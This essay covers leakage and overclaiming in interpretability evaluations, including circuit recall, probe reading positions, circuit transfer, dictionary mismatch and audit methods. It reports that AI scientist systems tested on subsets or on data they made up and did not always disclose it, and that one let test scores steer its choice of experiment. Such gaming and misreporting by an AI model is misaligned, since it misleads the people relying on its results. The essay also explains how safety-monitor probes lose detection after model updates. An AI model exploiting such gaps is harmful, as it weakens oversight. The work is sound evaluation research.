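The baseline also detects guessing, which a date rule can't prevent. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, it consistently denied knowing the circuit but often outlined an algorithm much like the published one. Other circuits are even easier to guess. The published groups in the circuit for completing a later year are the four feed-forward blocks and the eight attention heads, so sorting the components by type reproduces them exactly.

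An evaluation can also reward an interpreter for recalling a published mistake. One published analysis describes an attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues found that, across 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. If the published label were the answer key, an interpreter that recited it would score better than one that measured the head and disagreed.

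### Mixing noise into the evidence

To find out whether Claude relied on memory or evidence, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted the experimental results for the name task. They shuffled each result, for example by reassigning a head's attention weights to random tokens, and gave Claude a mixture:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

The evidence is intact at $\alpha = 0$ and entirely shuffled at $\alpha = 1$. Accuracy barely fell up to about $\alpha = 0.7$ and then dropped sharply, both for the interpreter that ran its own experiments and for the one-pass version. An interpreter that only recited the circuit from memory would do equally well at every level, so memory alone can't explain the results.

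The small loss at moderate noise could mean that Claude filled the gaps from memory or that the evidence remained readable. Suppose a head gives 0.87 of its attention to the right name. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the name still gets about $0.3 \times 0.87 = 0.26$, while the shuffled part puts about 0.61 on another token. The false signal is stronger in any one prompt, but if it falls on a different token each time, the right name still stands out over ten prompts.

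The sharp drop at high noise also doesn't rule out help from memory when the evidence is good. Claude could have used its memory to choose which hypotheses to test, and real results would then have confirmed the right ones, which shuffled results can't do. Claude also had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might have followed the noise even when it remembered a better answer. Memory remains a partial explanation, though how much it explains is unknown.

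Changing the correct answer would be a stronger test than adding noise. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) did this for agents that run experiments in simulated laboratories based on published cases. It changed a laboratory's hidden state but kept the written briefing word for word, so an agent that answered from memory of the source would give the old answer. The agents' conclusions followed the new state in 8 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict.

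A similar test for circuits would be to renumber the attention heads within each layer. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't affect what the model computes. An interpreter that recalled the role of "layer 9, head 9" would assign that role to the wrong head, while one that relied on experiments should do as well as before. The test would detect memory of head numbers, but not memory of which roles the circuit contains.

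Haklay and colleagues also scored the interpreter without the published descriptions. They swapped the weights of pairs of heads and measured how much the model's output changed, assuming that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They then scored each grouping of heads by how much more alike the heads were within groups than between them. On the name task, the published grouping scored 0.21, the interpreter's averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. This method avoids rewarding an interpreter for copying a wrong label, but an interpreter could still score 0.21 by reproducing the published grouping from memory.

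### Circuits that nobody has described

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that benchmarks based on reproducing published work are the most vulnerable to contamination, because those papers are very likely in the training data. One way to avoid this is to use circuits that have known answers but no published explanation.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, built from 84 of the small transformers in InterpBench. It leaves out the two trained on the name task because of the risk of recall. Each of the 84 models implements a known program, such as computing the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". The researchers used these programs to label the roles of 163 components.

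Their agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It observes each component, then forms up to three hypotheses about it and tests them by intervening on the component. Finally, it gives each component one of five role labels and a short description, and describes the overall task. Two language models judged the descriptions, and the lower of their scores counted.

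| Language model running HyVE | Correct role labels | Quality of role descriptions | Correct task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The five role labels are easier to guess than they seem because two apply only to attention heads and the other three only to feed-forward blocks. Choosing the most common label for each component type would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%), though an agent wouldn't know in advance which labels are most common.

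Agents can also work out the task from the examples alone. On a subset of 31 tasks, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent. Both scored 0.767 on task descriptions, but Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model. The score for role descriptions is probably the most informative of the three, and the best agent reached only 0.59.

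The benchmark reduces the risk of recall but doesn't fully satisfy a date rule. InterpBench dates from 2024, so later language models may have trained on its programs, even though the role labels are new. Khan and colleagues have now released the labels too, so future models may train on them. To avoid this, researchers could generate new programs and train new transformers for each generation of interpreters. The circuits are also small, averaging about two components each, so good results on them don't show that an agent can explain a circuit in a large language model.

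For a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. They chose a paper that appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the three commercial models, and wrote the reference descriptions of the circuit's ten components themselves. Claude got eight components right and two partly right, GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right, and Gemini got one right and two partly right.

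A date rule should use the date when the finding first became public in any form, which may be a preprint, blog post or code repository long before the conference paper. That date has to be later than the training cutoff of every language model in the pipeline, including the judge. The interpreter also needs to work without web access, because a search could find a paper published yesterday. Each newer interpreter needs the same check, since its training data may include findings that were safe to use with the previous one.

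### Words the model had not yet read

The order of words within a passage matters too. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activation at position $t$ can depend only on the tokens up to that point:

$$h_t = g(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t)$$

An explainer usually reads whole passages, including words after the token where a latent fires. Suppose a latent fires on "still" in "My parcel still hasn't arrived, and I want a refund". The explainer might write "demands for refunds", but the model had processed only "My parcel still" when the latent fired. The latent may respond to something more general, such as delays.

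This explanation could still do well on new passages, because emails about late parcels often go on to mention refunds. A test on held-out emails wouldn't reveal the problem if the judge also reads the full text.

Words after the token where a latent fires are legitimate evidence for a claim about what tends to follow. For example, checking the claim "When this latent fires, the writer often goes on to ask for a refund" requires the rest of the email. Later words also matter for a claim about the latent's effect on what the model writes next, although testing such a claim requires intervening on the latent. They are not legitimate evidence for a claim about what the latent detected, except in models such as BERT, which process the words on both sides of each token.

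The simplest check is to cut off every passage at the token where the activation was measured, for both the explainer and the judge. Another is to replace only the text after that token. This can't change the activation, so if the judge's prediction changes, it depended on text the model hadn't yet processed.

### Probes that read the answer after it appears

Suppose a researcher claims that a probe can predict whether a model will answer "yes" or "no", but takes the activations from the end of the response. By then, the model has processed its own "yes" or "no", so the probe only has to recognise which word it was. Its AUC could be close to 1 even if the activations before the answer contained no information about it.

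Models that predict whether a software build will succeed have closely related leakage problems. *A taxonomy for detecting and preventing temporal data leakage* divides these leaks into inputs that encode the outcome directly, measurements that depend on running the build, and other information from the future. A probe that reads the finished answer has the first two problems, because its input contains the outcome and exists only after the model has run.

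A probe can legitimately read the finished response when the claim is about detection. For example, a company might hold back each response until a probe has checked it for harmful content, and that probe can use every token. But results from finished responses can't support the claim that the model had decided to cause harm before it started writing, or that the probe could have stopped the model from starting.

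Researchers should choose the reading position before they fit the probe, and it should be one that would be available in use. For example, Duan (2026) read the last token of the formatted prompt, before the response began (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*). If a model reasons in writing, reading just before the final answer may be too late, because the reasoning can state the answer much earlier. In that case, the probe should read a position before the answer first appears.

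Reporting the score at several positions also helps. If the AUC is 0.6 before the answer and 0.99 just after it, only the 0.6 supports a claim about prediction. A control that reads the text up to the same point can then show whether the activations add anything beyond the text.

### Monitors validated on an earlier version

Companies often update their models, so a claim that a monitor is safe to use usually covers future versions too. Running held-out prompts through the old version can't test whether the monitor will work on later ones.

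To measure how well probes work after a model is updated, Duan trained probes on two open-weight models and applied them unchanged to updated copies of those models. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests likely to lead to a refusal. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, caused big drops in probe performance in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning caused them in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Private-information probes were the most fragile, with big drops in 57% of their cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes. The thousands of cases come from only two models and twelve kinds of update, because each combination of model, probe, layer, update and random seed counts as a case. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median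 of 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still there, but in a different direction.

A stable AUC doesn't guarantee that a monitor still works. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both unchanged after a model update. The table shows the results for four released versions of chat models.

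| Update | Harmful prompts flagged | False alarms after the update, relative to before | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.06 | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct → Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.3% → 83.9% | 2.25 | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct → Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.3% → 69.7% | 1.03 | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini → Phi-3.5-mini | 73.2% → 74.1% | 1.17 | 0.978 → 0.977 |

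The share of harmful prompts that the Mistral monitor caught fell from about three-quarters to just over a third, although its AUC hardly changed. The scores of harmful and harmless prompts fell together, so their order stayed much the same but fewer reached the threshold. Some of these updates also changed the model's settings or the standard text around each prompt, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes from those of the new weights.

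None of the 18 comparisons in Shire and Kim's main analysis met Duan's criteria for a failed probe. The two studies used different updates and different probes. Shire and Kim's probes averaged over many tokens, which may have made them more stable than Duan's, which read only one.

The position a probe reads from may matter for other information too. *Represented but misread* (2026) transferred probes for a text's authorship between versions of a model from before and after its later training. The probes lost little accuracy when they read the tokens of the text itself. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, probes did less well after the later training even when they were trained and tested on the same version. This happened in four of six model families, on at least one collection of texts.

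A company that has just updated its model can check the monitor by running stored prompts through the new version. Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought false alarms back to within 4% of the target, on average, in their first set of updates. The reset needs no new labels, but measuring how many harmful prompts the monitor catches requires labelled examples. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes built around a fixed set of reference texts survived updates better than standard ones, which might reduce the need for repairs.

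To support a claim about future model versions, researchers need a sample of past updates, with the probe always trained on the earlier version and tested on the later one. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used this order on snapshots from a model's training. One kind of probe, trained on an early snapshot, kept an AUC of about 0.75 on the final model, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56. If the researchers had trained on the final model, tested on early snapshots and presented the result as a forecast, they would have broken Kapoor and Narayanan's rule.

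## Matching the test prompts and models to those the claim is about

Test items can be new, contain no clues and come in the right order, and still be easier or more uniform than the cases in the claim. This is Kapoor and Narayanan's sampling bias, as in the autism study that left out borderline patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a clinic's patients are borderline, and that a model diagnoses 95% of clear cases correctly but only 65% of borderline ones. A test on clear cases gives 95%, while the accuracy for all patients is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.65 = 86\%$. In general, if a test leaves out a share $b$ of the population, the score is too high by

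$$b\,(A_{\text{kept}} - A_{\text{omitted}})$$

where $A$ is the accuracy on each part.

Kapoor and Narayanan also describe models that detect pneumonia in images. Models trained at one hospital did not generalise to images from another, because the hospitals produce images in subtly different ways. Testing on new patients from the first hospital wouldn't reveal this problem, because their images are produced in the same way as the training images.

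In interpretability, an evaluation that scores a circuit only on prompts the model answers correctly resembles the autism study. A circuit found and scored on one sentence pattern resembles the pneumonia models, and so does a dictionary trained and scored on web text but used on chat. These comparisons are inferences from the taxonomy.

### Prompts the model answers correctly

Many researchers drop the prompts that a model gets wrong. Haklay and colleagues did this when they studied how GPT-2 completes a prompt with a later year. Mueller and colleagues did it in the part of MIB that tests whether a method can locate a particular piece of information, such as the country a city is in. That test patches in activations from a second prompt, and they dropped an example if the model got either prompt wrong.

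This filter is sound when the claim is about how the model produces correct answers. If a model doesn't know which country a city is in, replacing its activations can't produce the right country, so this failure isn't evidence against the method.

The filter can remove a lot of data, though. Llama-3.1 answers 66.5% of MIB's city questions correctly, so at least a third of the examples drop out. Gemma-2 gets 65% of the additions right. If its errors on the two prompts in an example were independent, the filter would keep about 42% of the examples ($0.65^2$). A result from the remaining examples supports a claim about how Gemma-2 adds when it gets the answer right, not about how it adds in general.

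Filtering also makes it impossible to tell an explanation of the model from a good way of solving the task. Suppose a model is right on 70% of prompts, and a proposed circuit gives the right answer on all of them. If the test keeps only the prompts the model gets right, the circuit and the model always agree. On the full set, they agree only 70% of the time, because the circuit doesn't reproduce any of the model's mistakes. This difference matters most when the claim is about those mistakes, for example that editing the circuit would prevent them.

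Benchmarks apply a similar filter to whole tasks. In MIB's circuit tests on multiple-choice questions, every model that Mueller and colleagues kept for a task had at least 79% accuracy on it, and every model they left out had at most 73%. A 75% cutoff would produce the same selection, but the city questions and Gemma-2's additions show that they didn't apply one throughout the benchmark.

Tasks that a model can barely do can give misleading faithfulness scores, which is a technical reason to leave them out. The faithfulness formula divides by the difference between the full network's preference for the right answer and the fully ablated network's. If those preferences are −0.8 and −1, a circuit with a preference of −0.6 gets a faithfulness of $0.4/0.2 = 2$, although all three prefer the wrong answer.

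But an accuracy cutoff also limits which models the finding covers. In their study of copying, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept a model with 70 million parameters that got only 30% to 67% of prompts right, depending on how common the tokens were. Its results differed from those of the four larger models on several measures. A 75% cutoff would have removed it and made the pattern look more general than it was.

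Researchers who filter prompts should therefore report how many they dropped and how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on the dropped prompts, including when that answer is wrong.

### Circuits tested on other versions of the same task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, sentence structure or subject matter but not the task itself. One variant of the name task, for example, mentions three people instead of two. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing the top 5% of the model's connections, and 200 other prompts to test it.

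Let $C_i$ be the circuit found on variant $i$, and $D_j$ the test prompts for variant $j$. The faithfulness lost by using the wrong variant's circuit is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

The researchers counted a failure only if this loss was larger than the noise in the test scores, which they estimated by bootstrap resampling. The table gives the results for 136 pairs of variants in three models.

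| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred in 172 of 272 cases (63%), counting each direction of a pair separately. The box task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

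Some of the losses were large. Prompts in the box task list several objects and their boxes, then ask what is in one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on new questions of that kind, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Testing only on questions about the first object would not have revealed the drop, no matter how many new objects and boxes the prompts used.

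One reading is that the model uses different mechanisms for different variants, so a circuit describes the dataset it was found on rather than the whole task. The best evidence for this is the seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. Failure in only one direction is weaker evidence, because one variant may need everything the other does and a little more.

Results from Bayat Makou and colleagues support another reading, that circuits can look different but share one mechanism. They added the connections found only in circuits for tokens of a certain frequency to the connections common to all frequencies. On average, the added connections helped with other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as with their own, depending on the model. If they implemented a special mechanism for rare tokens, they should have helped mainly with rare tokens.

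To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, they confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

Even so, the copying circuits didn't transfer perfectly. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer tokens reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits found on common tokens reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits found on rarer tokens. Size can't explain the failures on the box task, where the researchers gave every circuit the same share of the model's connections.

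The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Continuing a repeated sequence is much like the copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the tokens were, whereas the drop from 0.93 to 0.27 came from changing which object the question was about. Their method also includes or excludes each connection for the whole prompt, so it can't show whether the model works differently at different positions.

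Finding the circuit on a mixture of variants would match the prompts to a broader claim, but a high score on the mixture wouldn't show that the model uses a single mechanism. In the variant study, the circuit found for Llama-3.1-8B on an equal mix of addition and box prompts had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits found on addition alone and on boxes alone scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, and −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. The mixed circuit shared 15% of its connections only with the addition circuit and 55% only with the box circuit, so it seems to be largely two circuits joined together. Researchers should therefore report the score for each variant as well as the average.

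### How the unit of comparison changes the result

Whether a circuit looks stable across prompts also depends on what counts as a part of it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares circuits made of whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) with circuits made of single neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, using six tasks, five models and 1,000 prompts per task.

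For each prompt $i$, they found a circuit $C_i$ containing the top 10% of units. The task's circuit $S$ then consisted of the units that appeared for at least half the prompts. They measured consistency as the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They also removed each task's circuit and measured the drop in accuracy on 200 held-out prompts. If a circuit is specific to its task, removing it should lower accuracy on that task more than removing another task's circuit would. The table gives the results for two ways of estimating importance, relevance patching and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

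| Measure | Method | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency across prompts (median) | Edge attribution patching | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit | Edge attribution patching | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits for different prompts share many components, but many of these may be ones the model needs for everything, so the overlap doesn't show that the model handles the prompts in the same way. With edge attribution patching, removing an unrelated task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Circuits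 made of dictionary latents, which Li and Subramani tested in one model, behaved much like neuron circuits.

A circuit made of whole components might therefore work on a new variant only because it contains general-purpose parts. Running a circuit from an unrelated task on the same prompts is a good control for this. The addition circuit's score of −0.17 on boxes comes from such a control, and it shows that the connections found for addition weren't enough for the box task. That test kept selected connections and ablated the others, while Li and Subramani removed whole components. This difference may explain why one study found task-specific circuits and the other didn't.

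Researchers also choose which connections to keep when scoring a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the circuit's selected connections with keeping every outgoing connection from any component that had at least one selected. The looser rule raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. In a transfer test, it can make circuits with very different connections all appear to work, because it restores many connections that the circuit-finding method left out.

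### Dictionaries trained on web text and used on chat

Researchers often train a dictionary on web text and then use it to study chat or safety, such as why a model refuses harmful requests. Testing on held-out web text can show that the dictionary generalises to more web text, but not that it works on refusals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it explains 70% of the variance on ordinary tokens and 40% on tokens in refusals. If tokens in refusals make up one in a thousand, the average is 69.97%, which barely reflects the poor result on refusals.

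In an early test of this mismatch, the 2024 post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues tried to reconstruct the refusal direction in a small Qwen chat model. This direction in the activations strongly affects whether the model refuses. A dictionary trained on web text couldn't reconstruct it from a few interpretable latents, and the dictionary's most relevant latent steered the model less well than the refusal direction itself. A dictionary trained on chat data did better on both counts. Both dictionaries used activations from the same chat model, so the difference came from the text. The post presents these results as preliminary, and they cover only one model.

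*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a smaller gap for Gemma. The researchers took public dictionaries trained on a base model, one not yet trained for conversation, and trained them further on chat data. The original and retrained dictionaries preserved the chat model's next-token predictions about equally well, but the further training raised the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction from 0.86 to 0.98.

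The paper calls this improvement slight, but it is larger than that suggests. The share of the reconstruction's squared length that is perpendicular to the true direction, which is $1-c^2$ for cosine similarity $c$, fell from 26% to 4%. The base dictionary still captured most of the direction, so using it on a chat model isn't necessarily a mistake. But the difference between the dictionaries didn't show up in the prediction scores, which were similar.

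The mismatch matters most when a researcher claims that a model lacks a feature. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a dictionary trained on a base model to its instruction-tuned version. It reports latents for the polite and apologetic wording of refusals, but none that marks confabulation, where the model makes up an answer. The model may have no such feature, or the dictionary may never have learned it. The researchers checked how well the dictionary reconstructs the instruction-tuned model's activations, but the Gemma result shows that a dictionary can score well on average and still capture a particular direction poorly.

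Researchers should score a dictionary on the kind of prompts they will use it on, including the chat formatting, and measure how well it reconstructs the direction they care about. If the claim covers several domains, the test should cover them too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) did this for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered, testing them on a range of datasets, including some they built.

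### Whether a mismatch counts as leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage, which earlier catalogues did not, because they think it comes from a spurious relationship and inflates the score, as the other types do.

The pneumonia models fit this account well, because a model that relies on quirks of one hospital's images benefits from information that won't be available elsewhere. The autism study fits less obviously, because leaving out borderline patients makes the test easier without giving the model any extra information. One could reply that the inputs separate the two diagnoses more cleanly in the test than in the population, so part of the relationship between inputs and diagnosis is still an artefact of sampling.

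Keeping the terms separate also helps in practice. If every mismatch between test and claim is called leakage, the word covers most overclaiming, and readers may assume that a better split would fix it. But splitting one hospital's images more carefully can't show how a model performs at another hospital. Whether a result holds in other settings is usually called external validity, and researchers who lack evidence for it need to collect new data or narrow the claim.

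Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish sampling bias from a failure to generalise to another population. If researchers claim only that a model detects pneumonia at the hospital where they tested it, their test data match the claim, and the score isn't wrong even if the model later fails elsewhere. If they claim that it detects pneumonia in general, the same test suffers from sampling bias.

The same distinction applies to a method scored on a small model trained to use a known circuit. MIB includes one such model, a six-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer, which Mueller and colleagues trained to complete sentences with the right name. The table compares how well several methods found that circuit with how closely their circuits matched two ordinary models on the same task.

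| Method | Built model: AUC for finding the known connections (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance from full model (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: distance from full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution patching, activations from an altered prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
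| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching did worse than random scores on the built model but was among the best methods on GPT-2. Edge attribution patching with average activations did well on the built model but much worse than the other methods on GPT-2. Model size alone may not explain these reversals. The measures also differed between the two models, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. Still, the table gives little reason to assume that a ranking from the built model will hold for GPT-2, let alone for a frontier model.

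An AUC of 0.81 on the testbed is valid evidence of how well a method recovers a known circuit in that transformer, but it shouldn't be presented as evidence that the method finds the right circuits in frontier models. To support that claim, researchers would need results from models much closer to the frontier, perhaps large ones with planted behaviours, and an argument that the method's accuracy doesn't depend on how small or artificial the testbed is. Otherwise, they can limit the claim to small transformers trained to implement known circuits and test the method on a sample of those.

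## Measuring the inflation and reporting the audit, with a worked example

After finding a fault, an auditor measures how much it affects the score by correcting only the faulty step and rerunning the whole evaluation. The auditor then reports both scores, with an interval for the difference.

### Changing one step and rerunning

The faulty score should come from the auditor's own rerun, because the published score may differ for reasons other than the leak. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran one of the logistic regressions in the civil war paper by Muchlinski and colleagues, they got an AUC of 0.78, although the paper reported 0.69. After they fixed the leak, the AUC fell to 0.54, so the leak had added 0.24. Subtracting 0.54 from the published score would have given only 0.15.

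Changing one step at a time also shows which faults affect the result. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen used stand-ins for the outcome, replaced missing values with zeros, and chose their prediction cutoffs in a questionable way. After Kapoor and Narayanan dealt with the stand-ins, the accuracy of the best complex model fell from 0.990 to 0.974. It stayed at 0.974 when they then changed the treatment of missing values and, separately, the cutoffs.

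For the interval, both versions should score the same test items. The auditor resamples whole people, or whatever other groups the items belong to, and computes both scores on each resample $G^*$:

$$\Delta^* = S_{\text{faulty}}(G^*) - S_{\text{corrected}}(G^*)$$

The interval is the middle 95% of many such differences. A sample with many hard items lowers both scores, so the difference usually varies less than it would if the scores came from separate samples. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (Ubaida, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared two models for diagnosing autism from brain scans this way. The models' AUCs were 0.679 and 0.648, each with a margin of about 0.035. The paired margin for the difference was 0.034, compared with about 0.05 if the scores were independent.

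Ubaida and colleagues also fully audited a diagnostic pipeline that had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.999. They fixed its leaks one after another.

| Change | Balanced accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | – |
| Remove two questionnaires whose labels follow exactly from their answers | 0.637 | −0.362 |
| Use real model outputs, and stop selecting the model on the test site | 0.557 | −0.080 |
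| Stop fitting the rule that combines models on the test participants, and report a better system | 0.646 | +0.089 |
| Stop using test scans to correct for differences between scanners | 0.632 | −0.013 |

The fourth row combines a repair with a change of system, so its +0.089 doesn't measure the leak. Ubaida and colleagues measured that leak separately by fitting the combining rule for the same system with the leak (AUC 0.697) and without it (AUC 0.682).

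The order of repairs also affects how much each one appears to change the score. With the questionnaires still in place, the score had almost no room to rise, so closing another leak first might have made little difference. An auditor who wants to measure each leak's effect should therefore also reopen that leak alone in the corrected pipeline.

### Large and small leaks in brain-scan research

*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya et al., 2024) compares leaky and clean versions of the same analysis. The researchers predicted people's age, reasoning scores and attention problems from the connections between brain regions, and measured performance as the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual values. The table gives the change in $r$ for one of the four datasets, with the clean score in the column heading.

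| Leak | Age (0.80) | Reasoning (0.30) | Attention problems (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing brain connections on all the data | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| Duplicating 20% of participants | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Splitting families between training and test data | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Correcting for scanner site on all the data | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 |
| Removing the effects of other variables on all the data | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

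The same leak inflated results most where the clean analysis performed worst. The clean analysis could not predict attention problems, but choosing connections using all the data produced a correlation of 0.48, which would look like a moderate success. This leak inflated results least in the largest of the four datasets, which had almost 8,000 participants.

The same kind of leak can inflate results by very different amounts. Splitting families hardly changed the results, mainly because 471 of the 605 participants had no relative in the dataset. In a separate test on twins only, it raised $r$ by 0.02 to 0.04. By contrast, almost every question in the study by Tong and colleagues shared a person with other questions, and splitting those groups was associated with a rise of about 0.17 in the probe's AUC.

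A leak can also change what a model learns without changing its score. Rosenblatt and colleagues compared the weights of the leaky and clean models. When the leak came from splitting families between training and test data, the median correlation between the weights was between 0.79 and 0.94, depending on the dataset and the outcome. A paper that interprets a probe's weights should make the same comparison.

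A single rerun is unreliable on a small dataset. With 100 participants, splitting families between training and test sets changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25 in one dataset. Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend repeating the split at least 100 times. Their figures come from fairly simple models of brain data, and they did not test leakage through tuning, so an interpretability researcher needs to measure the effect again rather than use a number from this table.

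### Flipping labels to detect access to the answers

A rerun requires the auditor to know which step is faulty. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used a test that does not require this knowledge. They studied AI scientist systems, in which language models plan, run and write up research. They had two of these systems build classifiers for sequences of coloured shapes, and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random.

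Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of flipped labels and $a$ a classifier's accuracy on the true ones. If the classifier has no access to the flipped labels, its expected measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + a(1-2\varepsilon) \le 1-\varepsilon$$

Even a perfect classifier should therefore score only about 80% or 70%. A score clearly above this ceiling suggests that test answers leaked into the method. How large the gap must be depends on the number of test items. At a ceiling of 80%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 items but 4 points with 100, so a score of 85% on 100 items could be due to chance.

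In 40 runs, Luo and colleagues found no case in which a system had used the test answers. Six runs scored above the ceiling, three of them at 100%, but the systems had tested on a subset of the data or on data they had made up. The systems' papers did not always disclose this. A score above the ceiling therefore shows that something is wrong, and an auditor can find the cause in the code. A score below the ceiling doesn't rule out a problem. In another run, the system made up a dataset and scored 66% against a ceiling of 70%.

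The ceiling also misses partial access. Suppose a method copies the test label for a share $c$ of items and is otherwise right 60% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped, its measured accuracy passes 80% only if $c$ is above about 0.55. The same reasoning leads to a more sensitive check. For yes-or-no labels, the method's expected agreement with the test labels is

$$\underbrace{c+(1-c)a}_{\text{unflipped items}} \quad\text{and}\quad \underbrace{c+(1-c)(1-a)}_{\text{flipped items}}$$

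The two rates add up to $1+c$. A method without access to the labels should have a sum of about 1, whatever its accuracy. If a method copies 10% of the labels, the sum is 1.1, which a test with thousands of items could detect.

In interpretability, the test suits probes and latents that classify examples into two groups, and explanation scores in which a judge predicts whether a latent fires. If the two groups are the same size, the formula and the ceiling also hold for AUC. Reconstruction error and circuit faithfulness have no equivalent ceiling, because neither compares the method's output with labels.

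Many leaks don't involve the flipped labels, so the test can't detect them. For example, a giveaway phrase in the prompt points to the true label, and so does an interpreter's memory of a published answer. To detect memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the evidence instead of the answers. If a test item has a duplicate in the training data and the two labels are flipped independently, the duplicate's label matches the test label only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. Flipping both labels together would fix this.

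Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system copied test labels, but they needed a separate check to find that both let test scores influence which experiment they selected. They gave each system's selection step five finished experiments and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. One system picked that experiment 49% of the time after the swap and never before it.

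### Model info sheets and the REFORMS checklist

Reruns and noise tests require the code, but reviewers often have only the paper. Kapoor and Narayanan designed model info sheets partly for this situation. A researcher answers 21 questions that support three arguments: that the test data stayed separate from training at every step, that every input is legitimate, and that the test data come from the population the claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan filled in sheets for the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that the sheets would have exposed all the leaks.

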